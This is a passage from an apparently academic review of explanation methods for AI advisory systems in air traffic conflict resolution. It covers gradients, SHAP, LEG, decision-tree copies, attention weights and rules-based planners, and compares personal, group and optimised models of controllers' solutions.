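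The most serious problem is that the zone never moved. Its centre was always at (20, 20), so the network could not learn the effect of a different position. Suppose one network calculates 2x + 5c and another 2x + 100, where x is the aircraft's position and c is a coordinate of the zone. With c fixed at 20, the two give identical answers on every flight, yet the gradient for c is 5 in the first and 0 in the second. A tall bar for the zone therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to steer around the zone wherever it is. Moving the zone and checking whether the route moved with it would test that directly.

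The bars also show how each input affects the Q-value of the best action, rather than how it affects the choice of action. If flying a mile closer to the zone lowered all three Q-values by 30, the bar would be tall, but the network would still choose the same action. Explaining a left turn would require the gradient of the difference between the Q-value for turning left and the Q-value for the next-best action.

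### Dividing the credit among aircraft

A controller would probably rather know which aircraft mattered than which coordinate. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, used a method called SHAP to identify the aircraft that mattered. SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here, the players are the aircraft and the winnings are the model's output.

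In a constructed example, a policy gives a right turn a probability of 10 per cent when no other aircraft is near. The probability is 70 per cent with aircraft B alone, 30 per cent with C alone and 80 per cent with both. Adding B raises the probability by 60 points if C is absent and by 50 if C is present, so B's share is the average, 55 points. C's share is 15 points, and the two shares add up to the whole rise of 70 points. The number of combinations doubles with each extra aircraft and passes 1,000 with ten, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of combinations.

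The shares depend on what the researcher substitutes for an absent aircraft. Deleting it, moving it 50 miles away and giving it an average position can each give different shares, and there is no obviously correct choice.

Hamm also drew "action heatmaps", which show the action the policy would choose in each of many possible situations, and so where it switches from one action to another. Such a map can show a controller when to expect a turn, but most of the traffic has to be held constant for the map to fit on a screen. *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* also looks for an explanation in the behaviour of a policy that moves aircraft between layers of urban airspace.

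Guo and colleagues used a third method, linearly estimated gradient (LEG), on policies that advise aircraft to slow down, speed up or hold their speed. Each aircraft in their simulated airspace gets a new instruction every 12 seconds, the interval at which en-route radar updates its position. LEG makes 1,000 random changes to the aircraft's positions and speeds, records the probability of each action, and fits the straight-line relation that best predicts the results. Formally, it finds the list of slopes g that minimises the average of

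[π(a|s) − π(a|s₀) − g · (s − s₀)]²,

where s₀ is the real situation, s is an altered one, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. A steep slope for an aircraft's position means that moving that aircraft would change the advice.

The altered situations are all possible. Guo and colleagues kept every aircraft on its route and did not let the aircraft under study, or any on a conflicting route, pass an intersection. They varied only speed and position along the route, because position determines the distances between aircraft. This is an improvement on changing one input at a time. In the no-fly-zone network, for instance, the gradient for position is calculated as if the distance from the target stayed the same while the aircraft moved.

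In the main example, aircraft 18 is flying behind aircraft 14 and ahead of aircraft 22. The policy became more likely to speed aircraft 18 up when aircraft 22 was brought closer, and more likely to slow it down when aircraft 14 was brought closer. Aircraft 14 was the nearest but had fairly low scores. Guo and colleagues suggest this was because aircraft 18 was slower than everything around it, so the traffic behind was the greater danger. A second group of three aircraft on one route showed the same pattern.

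Guo and colleagues also looked at four pairs of aircraft approaching an intersection. In three of them, the policy sped up the closer aircraft and held or slowed the other. In the fourth it sped up both, which they attribute to other traffic near the second aircraft. "The closer aircraft goes first" is a reasonable guess about the policy, but it still needs testing on new traffic because there were so few cases and the exception was explained only afterwards. They intended LEG for certification authorities working offline, who would have time to run such tests.

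Attribution can also describe how a policy tends to act over many decisions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a hypothetical trial in London's airspace, recommends permutation importance, which shuffles one input among many situations and measures how much worse the agent performs. If shuffling the distance between aircraft made no difference, the agent would have a serious fault. The agent has only about 8,320 adjustable numbers, very few for a neural network, but even so nobody can read its reasons from them. The case study also recommends plotting the probability of a turn against a single input, but warns that such plots assume the inputs vary independently, which distances, bearings and closing speeds rarely do.

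### Copying the policy with a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of questions, each of which leads to another question or to an action. A tree for the two crossing aircraft might test whether they will pass within 5 miles, then whether less than ten minutes remain, and then advise a turn. People can follow a small tree easily, but reinforcement learning has trouble producing a good one. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) reports that an earlier method failed even on cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. Its own method, VIPER, therefore trains a neural network first and then trains a tree to copy it:

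1. Run the network in the simulator and record each situation with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree choose the actions, and record what the network would have done in the situations that result.
4. Add these to the records, fit a new tree and repeat.

The third step is necessary because a mistake by the tree can lead to situations the network never encountered, where the tree would otherwise have no examples to copy. VIPER also gives more weight in training to situations where a wrong action could lose more reward.

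A tree loses detail when the original policy chooses from a continuous range of values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the resulting quantisation error as the network's output minus the tree's. If the network turns an aircraft 7.3 degrees and the nearest branch of the tree ends in 5, the error is 2.3 degrees. For the crossing pair, this error reduces the CPA from 7.2 miles to 4.9, just below the minimum. The problem is smaller for a policy that works in controllers' steps of 5 degrees, because the tree can have a branch for each step.

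The usual measure of fidelity for a tree is the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the policy:

fidelity = situations in which tree and policy agree / all situations tested.

This figure can mislead because conflicts are rare. Suppose a policy makes 10,000 decisions. It holds the aircraft's course in the 9,600 cases with no conflict and orders a turn in the other 400. The table compares three trees built to copy this policy.

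| | Agreement in 9,600 routine situations | Agreement in 400 conflicts | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 9,380 (97.7%) | 120 (30%) | 95% |
| Tree that always holds course | 9,600 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 96% |
| Tree trained with weights | 8,800 (91.7%) | 360 (90%) | 91.6% |

The ordinary tree agrees with the policy 95 per cent of the time but is wrong in seven out of ten conflicts. The tree that never turns an aircraft has the highest fidelity. If a wrong action incurs a penalty of 1 point in a routine situation and 50 in a conflict, the ordinary tree's disagreements add up to 14,220 points and the weighted tree's to 2,800. Controllers read the explanation of a turn mostly when there is a conflict, so the middle column is the most useful one to ask for.

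Guo and colleagues measured the fidelity of soft decision trees that copied two speed-control policies, D2MAV-A and D2MAV-NC, in two simulated sectors. Each question in a soft tree is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the answer is a probability of taking the left branch, not a yes or no. The table gives the results for their best version, which rescales the inputs first, and for an ordinary tree.

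| Policy and sector | Soft tree, 1 level | Soft tree, 3 levels | Soft tree, 6 levels | Ordinary tree, 6 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2MAV-NC, sector A | 46.6% | 90.8% | 95.8% | 85.8% |
| D2MAV-NC, sector B | 88.9% | 94.7% | 97.7% | 91.7% |
| D2MAV-A, sector A | 68.5% | 78.6% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| D2MAV-A, sector B | 57.5% | 79.0% | 88.2% | 71.3% |

The trees copied D2MAV-NC well but D2MAV-A much less well. In sector A, even a six-level tree failed to match D2MAV-A on more than a fifth of decisions, so a method that works for one policy may fail for another trained to do the same job.

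Guo and colleagues compare these figures with 33.3 per cent, the score for choosing among the three actions at random. A tougher comparison would be a tree that always gives the policy's most common action. Their reward penalised changes of speed, so "hold" may have been very common. In one case, a tree with a single question, and so at most two possible answers, reached 88.9 per cent, which hints that it was. Guo and colleagues do not report fidelity separately for decisions made close to a conflict.

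For controllers, they reduce the tree to a traffic map that highlights one input from each question on the path to the advice. In their example, the policy slows an aircraft near an intersection, and the map highlights the aircraft's distance from its exit, the third-nearest aircraft's distance from its exit, and the distance to the nearest aircraft. Only the last looks much like a reason a controller would give for slowing the aircraft. The software picks the input with the largest weight in each question, and the weights are fixed after training, so every explanation from this tree would begin by highlighting the aircraft's distance from its exit, regardless of the traffic.

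The tree in that example has three levels and disagrees with the policy on about 9 per cent of decisions. At one decision every 12 seconds, an aircraft receives 50 decisions in ten minutes, and the tree would disagree with four or five of them on average. Software could catch these cases by comparing the two answers and withholding the explanation when they differ. Even when they agree, the tree may have reached the action in a different way from the policy. The original policy still chose the speeds and the tree only explained them, so the method did not reduce performance. Guo and colleagues did not test how safely a tree would separate aircraft if it replaced the policy.

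A tree can also be the basis for an explanation in words. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), which does not deal with air traffic, trains a tree to copy an agent's policy and has a language model write an explanation from the tree. The tree may misrepresent the policy, and the language model may misrepresent the tree. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right only about 90 per cent of the time. For air traffic control, researchers would need to check the sentences against the policy as well as the tree, since an accurate description of the tree can still be wrong about the policy.

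### Attention weights

To make a decision, some networks calculate how much each neighbouring aircraft should count. These numbers are called attention weights, and they can be displayed without a second model. Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts*, built a conflict solver of this kind. It treats the traffic as a graph in which each flight is a point and each predicted conflict is a line between two points. Each line includes information about the closest point of approach (CPA), such as how soon it will occur and how far apart the aircraft will be.

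For each flight i, the network turns its own data into a list of numbers, q, and the data on each neighbour j into another list, k. Slightly simplified, the attention weight is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_j / √d),

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over the neighbours and the flight itself. The formula gives a higher weight to a neighbour whose list matches q more closely, and it makes the weights add up to 1. If the scores before the exponential were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

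The solver chooses among 32 actions, including turns of 10 or 20 degrees, a change of one flight level, small changes of speed and flying direct to a later point on the route. Vouros and colleagues trained it on real traffic from a sector near Barcelona. A model trained on 30 scenarios at once solved 37.5 per cent of the conflicts in six test scenarios, while one trained on the same 30 in successive batches of six solved 66.7 per cent. Another batch raised the figure to 90 per cent, with an average of 2.5 instructions per scenario. Six scenarios contain few conflicts, though, so one more success or failure could change these percentages considerably. A model trained on a single batch solved every conflict in training but only 28.6 per cent in testing.

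The controller sees the proposed action, the miles it would add, how far it would take the flight from its planned exit, and any new conflict it would cause. If a flight has several conflicts at once, the system adds a heat map of the attention weights. Vouros and colleagues say that the weights show how much each neighbour matters to the decision, but they did not test this. Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues report that the TAPAS project, which funded the work, later validated its prototypes.

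The network's design gives some reason for caution about the heat map. The network has two attention layers with eight sets of weights in each, so someone has to decide how to combine them into one map. By the second layer, a neighbour's data already include information about its own neighbours, so a high weight for B may partly reflect C. The flight's own data, such as its direction to the exit, also bypass both layers and go straight to the part of the network that rates the actions, and the heat map would not show that influence.

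In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a model to predict how aircraft will move rather than to give advice. They used four months of radar data from around Incheon airport in South Korea. They treat the model's attention weights as a guide to which aircraft influence one another.

Chai and colleagues present five minutes of one evening in March 2023 from the point of view of an arriving aircraft, AC3. For the first two minutes, AC3's highest weight goes to AC2, the aircraft ahead. Then the controller sends AC8 on a shortcut that puts it ahead of AC3 in the landing order, and the weight for AC8 rises sharply. Chai and colleagues suggest that a display of these weights could point out aircraft that need attention. In this example, however, the weight rose after AC8 had turned, and the controller who had ordered the turn had little need to be alerted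 to it. The model received only positions, so it had no information about the instruction.

Chai and colleagues call it an open question whether people can interpret the weights, and say that the relation between a model's attention and a controller's is not fully understood. They also note that controllers consider weather, procedures and airspace structure, none of which the model included.

### Do the weights and heat maps show causes?

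Saying that aircraft B caused the advice means that the advice would have been different without B. An attention weight does not establish this, because the network multiplies the weight by another number. Suppose B has a weight of 0.7 and C has a weight of 0.3, and the network multiplies these by 1 and 10 respectively. B then contributes 0.7 to the result and C contributes 3. A heat map of the weights would highlight B to the controller, although C contributed more than four times as much.

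Gradients have a different weakness. They can be zero for an input that matters. Suppose a policy advises a turn whenever two aircraft will pass within 5 miles of each other. The crossing pair has a CPA of zero, so moving B by a tenth of a mile would not change the advice. The gradient for B's position is therefore zero, even though removing B would cancel the turn. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny movement, but it does not measure B's importance.

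Attention weights, unlike a copied tree, are part of the calculation that produced the advice. An aircraft with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing through an attention layer. If the network has only one such layer and no bypass, the weights can usefully show a controller that the system has practically ignored a relevant aircraft. They are weaker evidence of this in the Barcelona solver, where information about that aircraft could still arrive through its neighbours.

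A rough hint about where to look may be enough for a controller if it is usually right. Researchers could test its fidelity by removing each neighbour in turn, running the policy again and counting how often the aircraft with the highest weight was also the one whose removal changed the advice. Neither Vouros and colleagues nor Chai and colleagues report such a test. The results would be less clear-cut when two aircraft independently block the same route, since removing either one alone leaves the advice unchanged.

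SHAP and LEG come closer to showing causes because they change the traffic and measure the result. The causes they find are within the model. They can show that the policy would have turned the aircraft the other way if C had been absent, but not whether C was a good reason to turn.

### A planner that keeps a record of its steps

Designers can build a system whose steps people can read, instead of explaining a network afterwards. Kent and colleagues did this with Mallard, their rules-based agent. It works in "systemised" airspace, where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side, so the outer lanes are 7 miles apart. Aircraft stay within a mile of their lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between two aircraft in opposite outer lanes.

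Mallard starts with the most efficient plan for every aircraft and simulates up to an hour of traffic, with variations in wind and in how quickly pilots respond. It also simulates 15 minutes in which the radio has failed and nobody receives further instructions. If it finds conflicts, it takes the earliest and classifies it by the two aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed. Each class has its own ranked list of strategies, drawn from a library with this general order:

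1. Move both aircraft to outer lanes, for aircraft meeting head-on.
2. Descend one aircraft.
3. Climb one aircraft, if the lower level is unavailable.
4. Separate the aircraft sideways while they exchange levels, then return them to their routes.
5. Match their speeds and put one behind the other.

Mallard inserts the highest-ranked strategy into the plan and simulates the whole sector again. If the change causes a new conflict, it tries to solve that one too, up to three successive repairs. If that fails, it goes back and tries the next strategy. It stops at the first plan that is safe for every aircraft.

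The researchers turned the record of the search into a conflict history that a controller can replay. The history links each conflict to its class, the strategy that Mallard selected and the resulting change of plan. Unlike a display of constraints, it shows why the system chose one feasible solution over another. The chosen strategy was the first on the list to pass the simulation. The record is also more faithful than a copied tree because it is a log of the decisions themselves.

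Experts chose the ranking, and the history cannot show why they put a descent above a climb, though controllers can at least argue with them about it. The simulator is also a statistical model that, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, predicts aircraft's paths using data from more than 20 million flights. When Mallard rejects a plan, a controller can see which conflict the simulator predicted, but not necessarily why it predicted that the aircraft would climb so slowly.

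The readable design limits what Mallard can do. It can use only the manoeuvres in its library, and it depends on the lanes, so people would have to take back control if a storm forced aircraft off their routes. It would not give one of the crossing aircraft a free 10-degree turn, because it moves aircraft sideways only between lanes. It accepts the first safe plan, even if a lower-ranked strategy would give a shorter route. The search can also become slow, because each plan needs a new simulation of the whole sector and, with six strategies per conflict and three repairs, the worst case is 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 plans. If none works, Mallard sends both aircraft to free levels and alerts the controller, which Kent and colleagues count as a failure.

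It is not known how much performance Mallard loses compared with a learned policy. Controllers and instructors who went through examples with the researchers said its logic broadly matched their own, and Mallard solved conflicts in a few simple training exercises. Kent and colleagues have yet to run the full set of exercises or test the displays with controllers. Their proposed working display shows the conflict history only when the controller asks for it, because they expect that much detail to burden controllers during live traffic.

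### Accurate explanations and better decisions

Computational tests cannot measure the burden an explanation places on a controller or show whether it leads to better decisions. For the D2MAV-NC policy in sector A, deepening the soft tree from three levels to six raised its fidelity from 90.8 to 95.8 per cent. It also doubled the number of questions behind each piece of advice, and every question combines data on six aircraft. The tests don't show whether a controller would understand the longer explanation or have time to read it before the next radar update.

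*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* notes that reading an explanation takes attention away from watching the traffic. A controller needs to know why a particular aircraft should turn, why it should turn now, and why by that amount. A fidelity score doesn't provide any of this information.

As well as running computational tests, Hamm showed explanations to 26 people from industry and research. Their understanding of the agents improved by 19 to 61 per cent, depending on the task, and their trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale. The better understanding is encouraging, but the higher trust is a gain only if participants did not also come to trust bad advice more.

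## Modelling studies: best for the individual, for the group or for an optimised model

A controller who knows which inputs produced an advisory may still want to know why it is better than another safe turn. The answer depends on whether the engineers built a personal, a group or an optimised model, because "best" means something different for each.

### Three answers to one conflict

Suppose two aircraft will meet in ten minutes. A controller would usually turn one of them 10 degrees, a group model trained on the solutions of the controller's colleagues would advise 8 degrees, and an optimised model would advise 6. In each case, the aircraft would fly 80 miles on its new heading before turning back.

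| Model | Turn | CPA | Extra distance on the outward leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 10 degrees | 9.9 nm | 1.2 nm |
| Group | 8 degrees | 7.9 nm | 0.8 nm |
| Optimised | 6 degrees | 5.9 nm | 0.4 nm |

The extra distance is the progress along the route that the aircraft loses by flying at an angle, 80 × (1 − cos θ). The aircraft loses the same amount on the way back. All three turns keep the aircraft more than 5 miles apart.

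The system recommends the 10-degree turn because this controller usually makes it, and the 8-degree turn because colleagues do. Only the 6-degree turn comes from a calculation about distance. A display could explain all three with the sentence "this turn resolves the conflict with a small detour". That would be accurate each time, but the controller would not learn which standard the turn met.

### How the MAHALO team built its models

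Westin and colleagues built personal, group and optimised models for the MAHALO experiments in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six traffic situations shown six times each. The researchers rotated the sector so that controllers would not recognise the repeats. In every conflict the two aircraft were at the same level and had a CPA of zero, so that the geometry would not favour one solution.

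The group models were convolutional neural networks, which detect small patterns in an image. They took the solution space diagram as input and assigned it one of sixteen labels, each covering a range of headings. Most of the ranges are 5 degrees wide, but the two nearest to straight ahead cover turns of 1 to 10 degrees, one to the left and one to the right. The turns of 6, 8 and 10 degrees in the example would therefore all have the same label, although their CPAs range from 5.9 to 9.9 miles. A network trained on these labels could learn that a controller makes small right turns without learning how much separation the controller prefers.

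The Italian group model was trained on 720 solutions, all from Italy, and the Swedish one on 1,296, including the same 720. More than half of the solutions behind the "group" advice in Sweden therefore came from Italy. The Italian solutions gave the Swedish network more training data, but an explanation such as "controllers usually do this" would need to specify which controllers.

The team could not train usable personal models because each controller had supplied only 36 solutions, little more than two per label. Instead, they looked for a consistent pattern in each controller's repeated solutions and built a model by hand for each of the 34 controllers. If a controller had mostly turned the same aircraft right to pass behind the other, that became the personal advice. Such a model is easy to explain, because a display could show how many of the six repetitions it matches. But because the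 models were built by hand, the MAHALO experiments do not show that software can learn a controller's preferences from one short session.

In the optimised model, a Q-learning agent, a simpler relative of the deep Q-network, only adjusted the settings of an existing rule-based solver, the modified voltage potential method. This solver treats aircraft like electric charges, so other traffic repels an aircraft and its destination attracts it. The settings were mainly the separation distance to aim for and how far ahead to look. The agent's score penalised losses of separation and detours. Nunes and colleagues called the agent a "supervisor" and considered it a middle ground between fixed rules and a fully learned policy. The design also makes part of the advice easy to state. A controller can be told that the solver aimed for 6.6 miles, although this does not explain why 6.6 scored better than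 8.

For the same two conflicts, the optimised models had target CPAs of 6.6 and 7.7 miles in Italy and 10.7 and 10.5 miles in Sweden. The Italian advice appeared about 20 seconds into the exercise and the Swedish advice after 96 to 114 seconds. The stated aims were the same in both countries, but the researchers had given the agent different look-ahead times and separation distances to choose from, so "optimal" meant the best of the permitted settings. An explanation that gave only the aims would have been identical in both countries and could not have accounted for the 4-mile difference in the first conflict.

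For some controllers, the personal advice was similar to the group or optimised advice, so a controller could not reliably tell from the turn alone which model had proposed it.

### Learning from one controller

In 2019 van Rooijen and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each of twelve novices, who had some familiarity with air traffic control but no experience of it. Westin and colleagues report that these personal models predicted each novice's solutions significantly better than models trained on everyone's solutions did. The pooled models had more examples, so the differences between people must have mattered more than the extra data. The personal models worked better for novices who solved conflicts more consistently.

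*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), a review of 16 papers in the journal *Aerospace*, gives a reason for caution about experiments with novices. Students with three hours' training chose altitude changes 72 per cent of the time, speed changes 19 per cent and heading changes 9 per cent, while professionals rarely use speed. The reviewers conclude that experiments with students are often not meaningful. That seems too strong for van Rooijen's main result, that a network can detect stable differences between people. But those differences may be smaller among professionals, who share training that novices lack.

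Tran, Pham and colleagues, in *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, collected far more data from one controller. They presented 500 conflicts on a web page, each with five aircraft and one pair in conflict. The controller dragged a turning point across the map until the conflict disappeared. A reinforcement-learning system then practised on 400 of the conflicts. Its penalty had this form:

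penalty = 1000 × C + 1.5 × D.

C is zero if the new route keeps a safe distance from every aircraft and rises otherwise. D is the distance between the system's turning point and the controller's. The system thus learns safety from a rule and everything else by imitating the controller. The formula has no term for distance flown, so a shorter route scores worse unless the controller would have chosen it too. A system trained by reinforcement learning can therefore still be a personal model.

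On the 100 remaining conflicts, more than 65 per cent of the suggestions had a penalty below 100, which Tran and colleagues equate with a turning point about 10 miles from the controller's. That is a loose match, because in the example the 80-mile legs at 6 and 10 degrees end only 5.6 miles apart, so the personal and optimised turns would both count as close. Tran and colleagues also did not compare the suggestions with a second controller's solutions. Any two sensible controllers might choose turning points within 10 miles of each other, so it is hard to know how much of the match is personal.

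Guleria and colleagues predicted the parts of a solution in sequence, including which aircraft the controller would turn, when, and by how much. According to the survey, they reproduced the decisions of two controllers and later of eight. This sequence is easier to explain than a single label because a display could show high confidence in the choice of aircraft but low confidence in the angle. It also needs a lot of data: Guleria's two personal models took more than 570 recorded conflicts and could predict only heading changes. At MAHALO's pace of two and a half minutes per conflict, a controller would need almost 21 hours to supply 500 solutions.

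Regtuit and colleagues tried to separate a controller's main strategy from occasional departures. Their software sorted similar solutions into clusters, choosing the number of clusters by measuring how distinct they were. It then rewarded a Q-learning agent for staying close to the path that a given strategy would produce. To test the sorting, they told a controller to switch among three set strategies, and the software found all three. The test had a known answer, which is a strength, but real inconsistency may not divide into distinct strategies. For example, a controller who turns an aircraft 8 degrees one day and 11 the next may not be following two strategies.

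### How consistent controllers are

A controller's consistency limits how well any model can predict that controller. Suppose a controller faces the same conflict six times, and sends one aircraft behind the other in four cases and in front of it in two. A model that always predicts "behind" will be right two-thirds of the time, and no model that always gives the same answer to this conflict can do better.

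The doctoral thesis *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) examined consistency because controllers had disagreed with disguised replays of their own solutions in a quarter of cases. The largest dataset came from sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland, who faced each of four conflicts four times without knowing that they were repeats. Westin counted a controller as consistent if at least three of the four solutions followed the same pattern. He compared the solutions at several levels of detail, from whether an aircraft passed behind or in front of the other to the exact number of degrees.

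How the researcher classifies a solution affects whether a controller appears consistent. Suppose a controller once turns aircraft A left to pass behind B, and another time turns B right and then A right, so that B passes behind A. The controller appears consistent if the researcher records whether the first aircraft to turn passes behind the other, but inconsistent if the researcher records whether B passes in front or behind. A statement that a controller "usually does this" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which feature stays the same.

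Controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as passing behind or in front, or moving one aircraft or both, but not about whether to turn left or right or by how many degrees. They also disagreed with one another, even in a Shannon conflict that Westin had designed to favour a particular solution. In that conflict, 45 per cent of the solutions moved only the first aircraft, 14 per cent moved only the second and 39 per cent moved both.

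Controllers are also more likely to pass the three-out-of-four test by chance when the choices are broad. A controller choosing at random would pass 62.5 per cent of the time if the options were "behind" and "in front", but less than 6 per cent of the time with eight equally likely turns. Consistency about passing behind is therefore weak evidence of a personal style unless the rate of consistency is well above chance.

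Experience may make controllers a little more consistent. Westin found experienced controllers slightly more consistent than trainees on one of the classifications, and the survey reports that Guleria's work suggests something similar. But the MAHALO controllers had between 4 and 36 years' experience, and only a few were highly consistent. Most varied which aircraft they turned, the direction of the turn and the CPA.

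The display can also change the preference. Westin recorded trainees' solutions on a simple version of the solution space diagram, then gave them a fuller version that showed the available speeds more clearly. The trainees tended to use more speed changes with the fuller display, though the difference was not statistically significant. A heading change that matched a trainee's habits on the simple display might not have matched them on the fuller one. This is a problem for explanation, because a display that explains the advice may alter the habits that the personal model learned.

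### Changing the weights

With the cost formula of Zou and colleagues, the advice changed from 6 degrees to 10 as separation gained weight. A simpler rule, constructed to compare all three turns, is

penalty = extra distance + k × (10 − CPA),

with both distances in nautical miles. The weight k is the number of extra miles the designers would have an aircraft fly to gain one more mile of separation, up to 10 miles. The model advises the turn with the lowest penalty.

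| Turn | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 1.23 | 1.24 | **1.26** |
| 8 degrees | 0.99 | **1.20** | 1.41 |
| 6 degrees | **0.85** | 1.25 | 1.66 |

Each turn is best for one of the three weights. The advice changes from 6 to 8 degrees when k is about 0.17, and from 8 to 10 when it is about 0.22. In the middle column the penalties differ by only 0.05, so a display that called the 8-degree turn optimal would overstate its advantage.

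The table also shows that a controller's habit can be optimal under suitable weights. But a controller who works in steps of 5 degrees may turn aircraft 10 only because 5 is too little, and may have no strong feeling about separation. An engineer who infers from the 10-degree turns that this controller would accept at least 0.22 miles of extra flying for each extra mile of separation could easily be wrong. A message such as "you prefer wider margins" would then misdescribe the controller.

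According to the survey, Guleria and colleagues combined the personal and optimised standards. They gave each candidate solution one score for matching the controller and another for saving travel time, weighted the two scores and picked the highest total. Suppose that in the example the 10-degree turn scores 1 for matching and 0 for efficiency, and the 6-degree turn scores the reverse. If, between those turns, the matching score rises in proportion to the angle and the efficiency score in proportion to the distance saved, the 8-degree turn scores 0.50 for matching and 0.56 for efficiency. With equal weights, it has the highest total, 0.53 against 0.50 for the other two. The system would then give the same advice as the group model without using any other controller's solution.

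Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust an optimised system within limits, and consider the separation margin the most promising setting. A controller who has set the margin to 8 miles already knows one important reason for an advisory based on that margin. The controller would still need an explanation of how the system chose among the turns that meet the setting.

### How a system could state its standard

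The easiest method is to name the model and its objective. A label could read "your usual solution", "most common among Swedish controllers" or "shortest route with at least 5.5 miles". This adds a few words to the display and requires no computing. The label matters more if the standard changes over time. The survey proposes starting new users with highly personal advice and gradually moving them to more efficient solutions. If the display did not show that change, a controller who had learned to read the advice as "what I would do" would gradually come to misread it.

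The text in MAHALO's fullest display gave the controller the model's target CPA, which is one result of the standard. It did not show whether the 10.7 miles came from personal habit or from a reinforcement-learning agent with few settings to choose from. The displays that Westin and colleagues describe do not name the model.

A system can also split its reward into parts. Hermans (2021), in *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, applied this method, reward decomposition, to conflicts between two aircraft. Instead of estimating one total future reward for each action, the network estimates each part of the reward separately. Hermans tracked losses of separation, instructions to the aircraft and deviation from the planned path, so the total for action a in situation s is

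Q(s, a) = Q_separation(s, a) + Q_instructions(s, a) + Q_path(s, a).

To explain why the system chose action a over action b, software subtracts each part of b's score from the same part of a's. The differences add up to a's total advantage. In the example with k = 0.1, the 6-degree turn scores 0.78 higher than the 10-degree turn on distance and 0.39 lower on separation, a net gain of about 0.38. A controller can see from these figures that the system gave up some separation to save distance, and how much each counted in the choice.

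The explanation has high fidelity in one respect, because the system chooses by the total of these parts. But each part is a neural network's estimate, so if the estimate for separation is too optimistic, the explanation will be too. The parts can show that distance outweighed separation, but they don't show why the weights made a mile of separation worth only 0.1 miles of flying.

Hermans used decomposition to help the designer inspect what the system had learned, and did not build a display for controllers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* is aimed at end users but deals with controlling the attitude of a Cessna Citation. A controller in live traffic would probably need the parts of the reward expressed in miles and seconds, since a reward of 0.38 has no meaning outside the training software.

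A contrastive explanation compares the advice with a specific alternative. One example is the message that 6 degrees would save 12 seconds over the controller's usual 10 degrees. Westin sketched others, such as that the system chose a turn because controllers typically solve these conflicts that way, or that turning the other aircraft is possible but needs a larger deviation. Westin doubted that controllers would have time to read text and suggested drawing the reasons on the traffic display.

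The consistency results suggest that when a message refers to the controller's habits, the system should predict broad choices and leave out the degrees. "You usually pass behind, but passing in front avoids a third aircraft" is more likely to be true than "you usually turn 10 degrees". When the prediction is uncertain, the system could compare its advice with the next-best safe option, which it can calculate without knowing anything about the controller.

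None of these projects showed controllers how the advice differed from their own likely choice. After the MAHALO experiments, Westin and colleagues still listed as a next step an explanation of why the advice is better than the controller's preferred solution. Of the methods described here, controllers have therefore seen only a partial version of the easiest one, a statement of the model's target CPA.

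### Objections to each standard

Advice based on a group average may suit nobody. The MAHALO controllers' average separation margins tended to form two clusters. If half of a group prefers 6 miles and the other half prefers 10, advice that aims for 8 satisfies neither. Averaging directions would be worse, because the average of a 10-degree left turn and a 10-degree right turn is no turn.

The MAHALO network avoids that absurdity because it picks one label instead of averaging the headings. Its advice can therefore suit the largest subgroup very well. The other controllers still get advice they would not have chosen, and the survey warns that conflicting strategies within a group can make controllers less likely to accept the advice. It suggests finding common strategies in recorded traffic and assigning each controller to the closest one. This would need much less data than a personal model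 and could give an honest explanation, such as "controllers who pass behind usually do this". There is also a case for some uniformity, as Westin accepts that individual styles suit some kinds of work less well, such as work on the flight deck.

Imitating controllers can also reproduce their poor habits, and Hermans points out that van Rooijen's model could never improve on the people it mimicked. A personal model may make a poor habit harder to notice, because the machine's advice seems to confirm the controller's own solution. Westin warns that matching a controller's style can increase trust regardless of how well the system performs.

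Engineers can limit the copying. Tran's penalty for unsafe routes is so large that the system is unlikely to imitate an unsafe solution, though it would still imitate a long detour. Hermans first trained a system on deliberately imperfect artificial demonstrations, then trained it further using rewards. It learned faster than a system without demonstrations and improved on the demonstrated solutions. Once a system has improved on its demonstrations, however, "this is how you would do it" is no longer a true explanation of its advice.

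Some of controllers' habits look poor only because the objective leaves out their benefits. Westin reviews earlier research which found that controllers often turn one aircraft behind another because this takes one instruction and little monitoring afterwards. A score based on distance does not measure that saving in work. Designers would need to know why controllers have a habit before an optimised system corrects it.

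An optimum depends on the weights its designer chooses, as the example and the gap between the Italian and Swedish models show. Supporters of optimisation can reply that these weights are at least open to inspection, unlike the unwritten weights behind a habit. A controller can dispute a rule that values a mile of separation at 0.1 miles of flying.

Some comparisons also give the same result under any reasonable weights. If the controller waits five minutes and then turns the aircraft 20 degrees, the CPA is 9.8 miles and the extra distance on the outward leg is 2.4 miles. If the controller turns it 10 degrees immediately, the CPA is 9.9 miles and the extra distance is 1.2 miles. The early turn is better on both measures, so their relative weights do not affect the choice. The controller might still prefer to wait, because one of the aircraft may be about to descend and the conflict may disappear.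 The objective omits that possibility, so changing its existing weights will not resolve the disagreement.

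## Experiments that varied both the advice and its explanation

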